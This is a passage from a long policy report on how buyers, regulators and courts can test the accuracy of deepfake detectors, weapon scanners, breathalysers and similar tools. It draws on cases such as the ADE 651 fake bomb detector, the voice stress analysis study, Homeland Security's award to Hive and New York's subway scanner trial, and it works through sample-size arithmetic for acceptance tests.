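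A central pool also looks affordable. One percent of Baltimore County's $2.6 million contract for gun-detecting cameras is $26,000, more than the roughly $20,000 that Evolv reportedly paid for its stadium test. A thorough test would cost several times as much, but many districts buy the same product and could split the cost.

Random assignment is harder. It needs several laboratories that can do the work, and for most kinds of detector there may be only one or two. It also needs someone with the power to impose it. Gujarat's plants had to submit audits and faced penalties that included disconnection from water and electricity. In most places, vendors don't have to submit gun-detecting cameras for testing, so a vendor that dislikes its assigned laboratory can withdraw.

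Repeat tests of detectors would need a different design from the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Auditors there often reported false readings, which engineers exposed by taking a second reading at the same chimney. A detector laboratory is more likely to run an honest test on files that are too easy, and a second laboratory using the same files would get the same inflated result. The second laboratory would have to choose new files of the kind that buyers see. It would have one advantage over the engineers, because a frozen copy of a program stays the same, while emissions can change in ten days.

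The value of accurate testing also depends on whether anyone acts on the results. The dirtiest plants probably cut their pollution because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. An accurate report that a detector misses half of all knives will change little if schools never read it.

### Three industries that already test detectors

Antivirus programs, breath-alcohol devices and face recognition systems that resist spoofing have had organised testing for years. Each industry has solved part of the problem.

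| | Antivirus | Breath alcohol (US) | Face spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Often vendors, sometimes readers of the reports | A federal laboratory tests for the road-safety agency; the maker supplies the device | Usually the vendor |
| Who picks the samples | The laboratory | The agency, in a public specification | The laboratory, following a standard |
| What the public sees | Scores for named products | A list of devices that passed | Often only a letter that the vendor chooses to publish |
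| How often tests repeat | Every few months | After changes, or if problems appear | When the vendor orders a new test |

### Antivirus software and the fight over test plans

Of the three, antivirus software is the most like a deepfake detector. Both flag some files and not others, and both face opponents who keep changing what they produce. AV-TEST in Germany and AV-Comparatives in Austria have tested antivirus products for many years, counting false alarms as well as missed malware. Because they repeat the tests several times a year with recent malware, a vendor can't rely on one good result for long.

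Vendors pay much of the cost of testing, so the industry has had to decide what they get in return. Many laboratories follow a voluntary standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and testers. To comply, a laboratory must notify AMTSO and publish a detailed plan before it starts a test. According to AMTSO's website, as quoted by TechTarget, this lets vendors review the plan and point out design problems.

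AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists eight products that the laboratory MRG Effitas tested, each with its full version number. The laboratory gave notice of the test on 20 May, started it on 26 May, and published the results in August. Only two of the eight vendors chose the formal status of "participant", but the laboratory tested the other six vendors' products anyway. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q1 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) records the previous quarter's round, which was published in May. Few buyers of deepfake detectors can find testing this regular.

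NSS Labs, a large American laboratory, thought the standard favoured vendors too much. In September 2018 it sued AMTSO and three vendors, Symantec, ESET and CrowdStrike. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, NSS Labs alleged that the vendors had agreed not to deal with laboratories that ignored the standard, and that advance test plans let vendors tailor their products to the test. It also claimed that vendors used licence terms to stop customers from lending their copies for comparative tests.

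The judge dismissed the complaint in August 2019 but allowed NSS Labs to try again. The complaint contained nothing to show that ESET had joined a conspiracy, and ESET had voted against the standard. The standard was voluntary and did not contain the licence restrictions. NSS Labs filed a new version in October and dropped the case in December, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that represented Symantec. No court decided whether a boycott had taken place.

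AMTSO wanted an exemption from the strictest antitrust rules, but Congress reserved that exemption for standards bodies that balance the interests of different groups. The US Justice Department's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) notes that AMTSO itself admitted that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The department argued that requiring, say, 70 percent of the votes does not produce real consensus if one group holds nearly all of them. The same concern applies to any future standard for testing deepfake detectors, because vendors have the most staff to send to meetings, while police forces and schools have almost none.

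NSS Labs had conflicts of interest too. It sold comparative reports to buyers, but also tested individual products for vendors under non-disclosure agreements.

Advance notice of a test plan lets a vendor spot real mistakes, such as a laboratory switching off a feature that every customer uses. But a vendor that knows exactly which attacks are coming can also prepare for those and neglect others. The obvious compromise is to publish the method and keep the samples secret, as NIST does with face recognition. Licence clauses that restrict testing are harder to defend, because a school that agrees to one may be unable to let a university test the product it has paid for.

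### Breath-alcohol devices

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first published a list of approved breath-testing devices in 1974. The current system dates from NHTSA's *Highway Safety Programs; Model Specifications for Devices to Measure Breath Alcohol* (1993). The maker delivers a device to a federal laboratory a week before the tests begin and may check that it works, but then has no access to it until the tests are over.

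The laboratory takes ten readings at each of several known alcohol levels. At 0.08, a common legal limit for drivers, the average must be within 0.005 of the true value. The laboratory also tests the device with acetone, which some people have on their breath. It tests the device again after heat, vibration and changes in voltage. A malfunction that stops the device from completing any test counts as a failure.

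The U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Ensuring Breathalyzers Are Accurate and Able to Withstand Legal Scrutiny* (2026) reports that 90 to 95 percent of devices fail the tests at first. The laboratory then works with the makers on improvements and tests again. The makers presumably thought their devices were ready, so the failure rate is a strong argument against relying on makers' own judgment.

Repeated attempts are reasonable for breath testers because the test covers most of what the device has to do. A maker that adjusts its product until it reads 0.08 correctly has made a better product. A vendor that keeps adjusting a deepfake detector to the same files may improve it only on those files. More attempts also make it more likely that a poor product passes by luck. A product with a 5 percent chance of passing each time has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A detector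 laboratory that allowed second attempts would need new files each time and should publish the number of attempts.

Breath devices are also much cheaper to test. They measure a quantity, and if single readings vary by about 0.004, ten readings are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.003. A detector is either right or wrong about each file, so measuring a low error rate takes thousands of files.

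NHTSA's rules address two problems that detector buyers also face. The first is that the maker chooses which unit to submit and might pick an unusually good one. If user reports suggest a problem, NHTSA can order tests of devices bought on the open market, and it can remove a device from the list. A tester of online detectors could similarly test the version customers get by opening an ordinary customer account. The second problem is that makers may change a device after it is tested. They must tell NHTSA about design changes so that it can decide whether to retest, and the U.S. DOT Volpe Center now says it retests devices after any modification.

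NHTSA's *Highway Safety Programs; Conforming Products List of Evidential Breath Alcohol Measurement Devices* (2017) names the devices but gives no scores, so buyers can't tell a device that barely passed from the best one. It does distinguish between versions, with a separate entry for units of one model above a certain serial number. The list also still includes devices, marked with an asterisk, that met only the 1984 specifications, which did not test accuracy at the lower alcohol levels added in 1993.

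A government laboratory still has some stake in its results. Volpe's staff defend its results in court, and the centre advertises that it has never lost a case. Finding a serious fault in a device it had already approved would be embarrassing and might call old convictions into question. But the laboratory avoids the main problem with vendor-paid tests, which is that the tester depends on giving passing grades to win its next customer.

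### Face systems and spoofing

A bank that lets customers log in with their faces needs to tell a live person from a photograph or a mask. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test this. Private laboratories such as iBeta, in Colorado, do the tests, usually for the vendor.

Deepfake tests should report the error rate separately for each kind of attack, as laboratories using the standard do for attacks such as printed photographs or silicone masks. Otherwise, success against easy attacks can hide a failure against a hard one. The laboratories also report how often the system rejects genuine people, because a system could stop every attack by rejecting everyone.

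ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark. It specifies how to measure and report errors, but leaves the laboratory, the buyer or a certification scheme to decide how many are acceptable. A product can therefore be tested in full compliance with the standard and still perform badly. When a laboratory does set a pass mark, vendors that pass typically get a letter they can put on their website. The detailed report usually stays private, and vendors that fail have no reason to disclose their results.

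A mask that fails in all 150 attempts could still succeed up to 2 percent of the time, because 150 is a small sample. If the laboratory used the same three masks throughout, the result is even weaker evidence about other masks of that type.

The standard covers only attacks in front of the camera. A fraudster can also bypass the camera and feed a deepfake video straight into the app, and a letter about masks doesn't show how the system handles that. A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers these injection attacks. A bank worried about deepfakes should ask which of the two the vendor's letter refers to.

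For deepfake detectors, the best arrangement would probably combine the antivirus laboratories' frequent tests and published scores with a laboratory that doesn't depend on vendors for income. The spoofing tests are the easiest to copy because vendors will pay for them and no government has to act, so buyers should expect to see many letters from such tests.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

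The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment before vendors can sell "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence when investigating or prosecuting crimes. The European Commission's 2021 draft also listed police deepfake detectors by name. The final text dropped that entry, but a detector that police use to decide whether a video is authentic still seems to fit the broader category.

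A system in a listed category does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a preparatory task. A vendor could argue that its detector only produces leads for a human examiner, which is how INTERPOL thinks police should use such tools. The vendor decides for itself whether the exemption applies, though it has to document its reasons and register the system.

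The conformity assessment for a high-risk system in this category involves no outside inspector. The vendor checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. The same applies to systems that schools use to detect cheating during tests. Vendors of remote face identification systems, however, can assess themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant European standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need an outside assessment, which a public authority carries out when the customer is a police force.

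Self-assessment under the Act is still better than an ordinary brochure. The vendor must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. It must also keep signed and dated test reports for ten years, show them to the authorities on request, and do a new assessment after a substantial modification. Breaking these rules can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act applies to every vendor in the category from the start, whereas the FTC demanded similar records from Workado only after the company had made an unsupported claim.

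The Act sets no maximum error rate for detectors and does not require anyone outside the company to repeat the tests. A police buyer would therefore be wrong to take the CE mark as proof of independent testing. Relying on the company's own declaration is hard to justify by the usual reasoning about when such declarations are enough, because a wrong verdict on evidence can do great harm and may never be discovered. The Commission can later require outside assessment for these systems.

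The Act as adopted applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems in these categories. Under the later date, a police force that signs a contract this winter can't assume that the vendor has done even the self-assessment, and would have to ask for the test reports itself.

### Licensed private verifiers

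Some people think self-assessment is too weak but doubt that governments can do the testing, so they want licensed private companies to do it. Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) proposes that the government set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators, and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and that developers who earned a certificate get some protection in lawsuits. Fathom, a nonprofit that supported the bill, calls such bodies independent verification organisations.

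Most of these proposals are aimed at developers of powerful general-purpose models, but the arguments apply to detectors too. Private verifiers can pay the salaries AI specialists command, and can update a test in weeks when new generators appear. Competition could reward verifiers that find cheaper and better ways to test. A government laboratory may be more independent, but it can be slow, as NIST's delayed text challenge shows.

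The main fear is that vendors will take their business to the most lenient verifier. Supporters reply that the government can revoke a lax verifier's licence, but Gujarat's regulator had that power too, and false reports were still common. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from finance, in a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

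Legal protection for certified products would give vendors even more reason to look for a lenient verifier, because a certificate would help them defend against claims from injured people as well as sell the product. If the certificate is wrong, a person whom the detector wrongly flagged might find it harder to win a case.

Revoking licences works best when failures are easy to see. If a licensed lift inspector is careless, lifts break down and people notice. But a verifier that approves a poor essay detector may never be found out, because schools seldom learn which accusations were false. The regulator would therefore need its own evidence, which it could get, for example, by keeping a secret set of files and rerunning a random fifth of the verifiers' tests on it. This would require some technical staff, but far fewer than testing every product. The regulator could also assign the verifiers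 and collect the fees, as in Gujarat. Vendors would probably resist this, and some verifiers might too, because it removes most of the competition for customers that the market model relies on.

The British government has been more cautious. In its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, it said it was too early to accredit the firms that do the assessments, and favoured working towards professional certification for the individual assessors. This order makes sense because accreditation presupposes an established test method, which many AI products don't have yet. Accrediting firms now would give them an impressive credential before anyone had agreed on what a good test looks like.

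## How police forces and public offices buy detectors

Public buyers have the most power over a vendor before they sign, because the vendor still wants the sale. They can demand error rates, run their own test or make payment depend on the result. A typical purchase has six stages, and the buyer could consider evidence of accuracy at each one.

| Stage | Evidence the buyer could ask for | What often stands in for it |
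|---|---|---|
| Need | How common the problem is, and what each kind of mistake would cost | A recent shooting or scandal |
| Specification | Maximum error rates on files like the buyer's own | A list of features |
| Tender, or award without competition | A blind test of every bidder | References, rankings and government designations |
| Trial | Counts of false alarms and of planted items missed | A demonstration, or a month of ordinary use |
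| Contract | Agreed error rates, and a remedy if the product exceeds them | The vendor's standard terms |
| Renewal | A new test of the current version | A lack of complaints |

The buyer's specification matters a lot because bidders only have to meet the conditions in it. A 2024 Kansas bill would have offered schools up to $5 million for gun-detecting cameras. The Associated Press reported that the software had to be patented, already in use in at least 30 states and able to recognise 300 subclasses of firearm, among other conditions, and that only ZeroEyes met them all. Use in 30 states is evidence that a product sells well, but it doesn't show how accurate the product is. A limit on false alarms per camera per month would have been more useful to schools, and other companies could have competed to meet it.

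The bill also required a designation under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 US law that encourages companies to sell anti-terrorism products by limiting what they can owe in lawsuits after an attack. The Department of Homeland Security considers whether a product works before granting one, so a designation is some evidence of quality. But the department relies heavily on material from the applicant and does not publish error rates for buyers to compare. The law also generally shields customers from such lawsuits, so a school board could have a sound legal reason to choose a designated product over a more accurate one.

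Rankings and market guides mainly help buyers find bidders. Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence's *2025 Deepfake Detection Market Report & Buyer's Guide* (2025) profiles ten vendors and states that few formal standards or certifications exist for deepfake detectors. Many buyers therefore rely on demonstrations and what other customers tell them, both of which have proved badly unreliable in the past.

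### The bomb detector that passed its demonstrations

The British businessman James McCormick sold the ADE 651, a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna, as a bomb detector, but it could not detect anything. According to Corruption Tracker's *The Worldwide Fake Bomb Detector Scam*, similar devices cost about £2 each to assemble and usually sold for around £5,000, sometimes for much more. Iraq spent £53 million on at least 5,000 of them.

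The antenna swings when the operator's hand tilts slightly. Operators who know where the explosives are tend to tilt their hand that way without meaning to, as dowsers do with their rods. In 2009 Major General Jihad al-Jabiri, who ran the Iraqi interior ministry's bomb directorate, demonstrated the device to a New York Times reporter with weapons in plain view. The antenna pointed to them when a policeman held the device but not when the reporter did. Skeptic's *Those Damn Magic Sticks* points out that the policeman could see the weapons and knew what the general expected.

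Daily use also failed to show that the device did not work. If officers searched a car after an alert and found nothing, they could blame perfume or the driver's gold fillings, according to a passage Schneier quotes in *The Doghouse*. Most checkpoints used the device instead of searching vehicles, so a bomb it missed would pass through unnoticed.

A blind test is enough to expose such a device. In 2002 Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, ran a double-blind test of a forerunner called the Mole, in which neither the operator nor anyone nearby knew where the explosive was. The Mole proved useless. Dale Murray, who designed the test, already thought the device was ridiculous, but he told the magazine writer excerpted in Longreads' *How a British businessman named James McCormick made millions selling fake bomb-detectors* (2013) that some people would remain unconvinced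 without a rigorous test. In 2010 Thai government scientists tested the GT200, a sister product, by hiding explosive in one of four boxes 20 times. The operators found it four times, while guessing would find it five times on average.

Buyers could have learned much earlier that the GT200 did not work. British army engineers found a version of the device unreliable in 1999, but Gary Bolton, who sold the GT200, doctored letters to claim that they had recommended it. Home Office scientists found in 2001 that the device was a fake. Yet the British embassy in Mexico and the government's trade promotion body later helped the sellers market it, so a foreign buyer could easily have believed that Britain vouched for it.

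Better testing alone would probably not have stopped the Iraqi purchase. A US inspector general estimated that 75 percent of McCormick's revenue went to bribes, and a bribed official has a reason to avoid a blind test. This is a reason to have someone outside the purchasing office run the test, and to publish the result where rival bidders and journalists can find it.

Britain banned exports of the devices to Iraq and Afghanistan in 2010. In 2013 British courts sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison and Bolton to seven, and an Iraqi court gave al-Jabiri four years for corruption. Iraq did not ban the devices until July 2016, after another bombing in Baghdad.

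### Why satisfied customers are weak evidence

Voice stress analysis is a more ordinary case, since the software is real and most buyers acted in good faith. It looks for tiny changes in a speaker's voice that supposedly come from the stress of lying. The maker of the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) said that more than 1,400 US police agencies used it. CVSA cost $11,500 on average with training, or over $16 million across those agencies.

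The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm, paid for a field test described in its *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008). Researchers asked 319 men who had just arrived at an Oklahoma jail whether they had recently used any of five drugs, then compared their answers with urine tests. They tested CVSA and a rival, Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), in separate periods. Both companies approved the questions and the format, and their certified examiners also interpreted the recordings, so neither company could easily claim that untrained users had misused its product.

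| | Lies flagged | Truthful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CVSA | 8% | 10% |
| LVA | 21% | 5% |
| Average reported for both | 15% | 8.5% |

The National Institute of Justice concluded that the two voice stress programs, CVSA and LVA, were no better than flipping a coin. This seems right for CVSA, which flagged truthful answers slightly more often than lies. LVA flagged lies at about four times the rate of truthful answers, which would be useful if it held up. But only about 45 of the men lied, and they were split between the two products, so LVA's better result may be luck. LVA also missed nearly four lies in five. The full report, *Voice Stress Analysis in a Jail Setting*, adds that experts and novices often read the same output differently, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.52 depending on the drug.

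Yet the software may have made people more honest. Fourteen percent of the men lied about their drug use, compared with 40 percent in an earlier study at the same jail that did not use the software. The studies involved different men, and the earlier interviews were four times as long, so the software may not explain the whole gap. But psychologists have often found that people lie less when they think a machine can catch them.

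An honest detective could therefore see suspects admit more and recommend the software to other forces, even if its verdicts were worthless. A convincing fake would have much the same effect, at least until people learned it was fake. Truthful suspects whom the software flags are also at risk, because an interrogator who trusts it will press them harder. The National Institute of Justice mentions reports of false confessions in cases that used voice stress analysis.

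A buyer who calls another police force for a reference should ask how it checked whether the detector's results were correct. If the force never checked, its satisfaction is evidence that the product is convenient, and perhaps that it frightens suspects, but not that it is accurate.

### Homeland Security's award to Hive

In September 2025 the Department of Homeland Security awarded a $150,000 contract without competitive bidding to Hive, whose image detector appeared in several of the tests described earlier. According to MIT Technology Review, the department's investigators wanted to separate AI-made images of child abuse from photographs of real children, so they could focus on victims who need rescue. The department justified the choice partly by citing a University of Chicago study that had ranked Hive's detector first.

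*Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024) is a careful study of a different task, since its stated focus is art and not telling deepfakes from real photographs. The researchers collected 280 works by 53 human artists in seven styles, such as anime, oil painting and watercolour, and had five AI generators make 350 comparable pictures. Only 40 of the human works were photographs, and the researchers chose those as art. Hive was 98.03 percent accurate, missed 3.17 percent of the AI pictures and flagged none of the human ones.

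Hive appears to have judged even fewer human works, 210 rather than 280. The study's figures for Hive's accuracy and its share of "not sure" answers both fit 210, as does the 0.48 percent false positive rate of a combination of Hive and two other detectors, which is one mistake in about 210. Hive raised no false alarms on those works, but its actual false positive rate on similar art could still be as high as 1.4 percent. If the 210 works included all 40 photographs, the rate for photographs alone could be as high as about 7 percent.

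False positives matter most to Homeland Security because investigators could stop searching for a child if a detector flags a real photograph as AI-made. Missing an AI image mainly wastes their time.

AI images are also much rarer in this work than in the study, where they made up more than half of the sample. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds abuse images online and has them removed, reports in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded in 2025 were AI-made, about 1 percent. A detector with the study's miss rate, run on all 449,298 images, would correctly flag about 4,400 of the AI-made ones. If its false positive rate were 1.4 percent, it would also flag more than 6,000 photographs of real children, so most of its flags would be wrong. The true false positive rate may be far lower, but the Chicago study doesn't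 rule out 1.4 percent. The share of AI images may also be different at Homeland Security, particularly if investigators submit only images they already suspect are AI-made.

Abuse images often circulate for years, and people crop, compress and edit them. In the Chicago study, JPEG compression reduced the share of AI images that Hive caught by only about five percentage points. Glaze, which subtly changes artworks to protect them from imitation by AI, had a larger effect. After the researchers applied it to all the pictures, Hive flagged 3 percent of the human works as AI-generated and missed 32 percent of the AI ones.

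The purchase had some justification. Hive's chief executive told MIT Technology Review that the detector looks for traces of AI generation that do not depend on what the picture shows, which is plausible. More recent evidence also supports Hive on the error that matters most, mistaking real photographs for AI-generated ones. In Ali's 2026 test, the detector flagged none of 200 ordinary photographs, and he puts the upper limit on this error rate at 1.83 percent. (His limit is two-sided and so slightly stricter than the one used here.) The award was small and began with a three-month trial. Homeland Security can also lawfully hold the relevant images, which almost no outside researcher can. It was therefore unusually well placed to run the missing test on solved cases, where investigators already know which children are real, but it does not appear to have published any results.

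### What New York's subway trial could measure

New York City tried Evolv's scanners in its subway for 30 days in the summer of 2024 before deciding whether to buy them. After the trial, but before the police released any figures, Mayor Eric Adams called the programme "very impressive", according to ArcaMax. The police eventually published a four-sentence statement. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* summarises its figures as 2,749 scans at 20 stations and 118 false alarms, a rate of 4.29 percent. Police found no guns but recovered 12 knives, CBS News reported.

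This is better than most buyers manage, because the trial measured the false alarm rate at the buyer's own site. If the scanners' alarms led police to all 12 knives, about one alarm in 11 was right. The false alarm rate was far lower than the one in four that observers saw at New York museums and other venues. Passengers may carry fewer laptops than museum visitors, or the police may have used a less sensitive setting, which would also miss more weapons.

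Police had no reason to search passengers who set off no alarm, so the trial could not measure how many knives the scanners missed. The scanners found no guns in 2,749 scans, which is also hard to interpret. If one passenger in 5,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would find none in that many scans more than half the time. Passengers with guns could also have seen a scanner ahead and walked away.

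The police could have measured misses by sending plainclothes officers through with disabled guns and knives, without telling the scanner staff who would be carrying them or when. If the scanners detected the same kind of gun in 59 out of 59 attempts, the police could say with 95 percent confidence that the scanners miss fewer than 5 percent of such guns carried in similar ways. At one attempt every 15 minutes, this would take about 15 hours. The statement also left out how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners needed and how many passengers refused, all of which a transit system would need to estimate the cost. The police had not signed a contract with Evolv when the figures came out.

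### A local acceptance test

A buyer can withhold full payment until the product passes an acceptance test. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, tells forces in its guidance to decide how they will measure a tool's performance before testing it on data it was not trained on. A force usually can't see a vendor's training data, so the safest test files are recent ones that have never been online.

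The number of genuine files depends on the false positive rate the buyer will accept. Suppose a police force wants to show that a deepfake detector flags fewer than 1 percent of genuine videos. A detector that flags exactly 1 percent has a 0.99ⁿ chance of raising no false alarm on n videos. The force needs the smallest n that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

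That makes 299 videos, with no false alarms allowed. The drawback is that a good detector can fail through bad luck. One that flags only one genuine video in 1,000 would still raise at least one false alarm in about a quarter of such tests. Using more videos and allowing a mistake or two is fairer to the vendor and just as strict with a poor product:

| Genuine files | False alarms allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
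|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 97% |

The buyer must choose a row before it sees any results. If a force fails a detector on the first row and then adds videos until the detector passes on the second, it gives a poor product an extra chance to pass.

The files should come from as many separate sources as possible. A force could ask 299 employees for one phone video each and send the videos through the messaging apps that witnesses use. A school testing an essay detector could use unpublished essays that pupils handed in before chatbots existed, one per pupil. A detector that passes the test could still wrongly flag just under 1 percent of the essays that pupils wrote themselves. If a school checks 5,000 such essays a year, that would be nearly 50 false flags.

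The buyer also needs to add known fakes to the test, since genuine files can't be used to measure how often the detector misses a fake. A hundred is a reasonable start, for example 20 from each of five generators, including at least one released in the last few months. If the detector misses ten of the hundred, its true miss rate on that mix is probably between 5 and 18 percent. Twenty fakes per generator are too few to measure a precise rate for each, but enough to notice if the detector misses nearly everything from one generator.

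Scoring should be blind. One person keeps the list of right answers, gives the files neutral names and shuffles their order. Someone else runs the files through an ordinary customer account, at the threshold the force will use, and records each result before seeing the list. If the detector is an online service, the vendor shouldn't know which files belong to the test. The force should count refusals separately and decide beforehand how many it will tolerate.

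The force should rerun the test after each update to the detector, as a forensic laboratory would. If the detector runs online, the vendor may have kept the test files and trained on them, so the force should hold some files back for later rounds and add fakes from new generators.

This testing might take one person a week or two, mostly to collect the files. That is a lot of work for one small school but very little compared with what some of these contracts cost. According to EFF, one Kentucky school district spent $17 million on Evolv's scanners. Gunshot sensors and gun-detecting cameras need a different test because they run continuously. The buyer would count false alarms per week of normal operation and stage events that the reviewers don't expect.

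### Contract terms that give the test force

In the credence-goods experiment described at the start, sellers mostly treated buyers properly when they were liable for inadequate work. A contract can create similar liability if it says in advance which test counts and what happens if the product fails. Useful terms include:

- The vendor states both error rates, the threshold and the product version in the contract itself, where they bind it more clearly than a brochure would.
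- The buyer may test the product at any time, let a university or laboratory do so, and publish the results. This overrides any licence clause that forbids testing.
- The vendor gives notice, say 30 days, before it changes the model or the threshold, and keeps the old version available until the buyer has tested the new one.
- If the product fails the agreed test, the vendor has a fixed time to correct it. After a second failure, on new files, the buyer may leave and recover the unused part of its payment.
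- The vendor keeps a record of every item the product examined and its score, including items that its own staff filtered out, and the buyer can inspect that record.
- The contract renews only after a new test.

The second test on new files protects a good vendor from bad luck, but it also roughly doubles a poor product's chance of passing, from 5 to nearly 10 percent. The exit clause is probably the most useful term for schools. Some of Evolv's school customers could leave their contracts early only because the FTC's order gave them that right.

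Vendors object to testing mainly on grounds of secrecy and cost. Evolv argues that disclosing details would help attackers. That applies to a list of missed knives, but overall error rates reveal much less, and the buyer can keep the test files and the worst failures confidential. Vendors may also say that testing would expose trade secrets, but an acceptance test needs only the product's outputs, which the customer is already paying for.

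The cost objection is stronger. A company that sells to 500 school districts can't support 500 different tests, and one that might have to refund customers will raise its prices. A small company with a good detector may decide not to bid, leaving the market to larger companies with more lawyers. Buyers could answer most of this objection by agreeing on one demanding shared test and each adding a short local check.

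### Purchasing rules in the United States and Britain

The main instructions for US federal agencies are in OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office that says agencies should work out early whether a purchase involves "high-impact" AI. According to Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, contracts must address performance validation and testing before the award. An analysis on JD Supra adds that agencies must secure the right to monitor a system's performance regularly and should be ready to retire systems that are no longer worth their cost. It also notes that monitoring could lead to cases under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors that deceive it. Such a case would be a much bigger threat to a vendor than the FTC's usual order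 to stop making a claim.

Under the memo, each agency decides what counts as good enough, so an agency could comply with a weak test. The memo also binds only federal agencies, so a school board can ignore it. The Kenwood cameras, the Utica scanners and most voice stress software were local purchases.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, has also issued an AI clause for federal contracts, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October with some changes that industry groups had asked for (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The clause may not help many buyers of detectors. The draft dealt with purchases of large language models (Robles 2026, *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*), so it could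 cover a chatbot filter but would hardly suit a weapons scanner. The main complaints from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies were about the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the draft's "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

Britain is trying to centralise more of the testing. In June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre for the 43 police forces of England and Wales, with £75 million over three years. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) says that the centre's AI Lab will test commercial products on police data to help chief officers make better-informed purchases. It will also work on national contracts to get lower prices. Testing a product well once for all 43 forces would meet much of the objection about cost, and a national buyer can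 insist on terms that a small force could not. PoliceAI also aims to give forces benchmarked deepfake detectors, and the Home Office's planned evaluation framework might supply the test for them.

Chief officers still decide what to buy, so a force could choose a product that did badly in the Lab's tests or that the Lab never tested. The government also wants the centre to speed up the adoption of AI, which conflicts with its job of testing products, and the Lab will tune some products before forces use them. A team that has spent months improving a detector and has promised it to ten forces will find it harder to announce that it doesn't work. In *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the UK government promises independent tests of accuracy and bias. These would solve the problem if the testers did not answer to the people responsible for adoption.

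It is also unclear how much forces will disclose about their testing. PoliceAI promised the first version of a public register of police AI tools by autumn 2026, with details of what forces have done to check that each tool is reliable. But the government expects the disclosure policy to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, which include commercial interests and law enforcement. A vendor or a force could use either exemption to argue for keeping error rates out of the register. An entry that records only that a force "tested" its detector would be of little use to the next buyer or a defence lawyer.

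Outside pressure may make the national centre more open. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* describes a report that calls for independent national evaluation of police AI beyond face recognition, compulsory transparency and stronger procurement standards. In November Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including the plan to buy more of it nationally. One of the inquiry's questions is what the government should learn from earlier national projects, such as the abandoned attempt to modernise the Police National Database (Home Affairs Committee, *New inquiry*, 2026). A national centre should have to meet a higher standard of proof than a single force, because if it chooses a bad detector, 43 forces may end up using it.

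## How courts decide whether to trust a detector

If nobody tested a detector before the police bought it, a judge may be the first person with the power to demand proof that it works. For technical evidence, US federal courts ask whether an item is what the party offering it says it is, such as a real recording of the defendant. They ask separately whether a technical opinion, such as "this recording is a deepfake", comes from a reliable method.

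### Authenticity and reliability

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for authenticity. The party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. A witness who was there and says the video shows what happened is usually enough. The judge doesn't have to believe the witness, because the jury makes the final decision.

Rule 702, which covers expert opinions, is stricter. The judge must find it more likely than not that the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The Supreme Court made judges responsible for screening scientific evidence in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Many state courts follow *Daubert*. Others, including California's, mainly ask whether scientists in the field generally accept the method.

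If a defendant says that the prosecution's video is fake and offers a detector's score to prove it, the video has to satisfy Rule 901 and the score has to satisfy Rule 702, which is a harder test.

### The Daubert factors and a deepfake detector

Daubert suggests five factors for a judge to consider. A judge can give each one more or less weight and need not treat them as a checklist.

- Testing: whether anyone has checked the method against known answers. For a detector, the useful test is one on the same version, at the same threshold, with files like the one in dispute.
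- Peer review and publication: a journal article may describe the research model behind a product, but the vendor may have retrained the model several times since.
- The known or potential error rate.
- Standards that control how people use the method: a laboratory might fix the threshold in advance, for example, and forbid examiners to try several detectors and report only one.
- General acceptance: this is weak for deepfake detectors, since even NIST says that the field has no well-established metrics or tests. Strong sales to police forces are not the same as acceptance by scientists.

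The error rate is probably the most informative of the five factors, but which error rate matters depends on who is offering the result. The judge needs the false positive rate if a defendant offers a flag as evidence that a video is fake, and the false negative rate if a prosecutor offers a clean result as evidence that the video is genuine.

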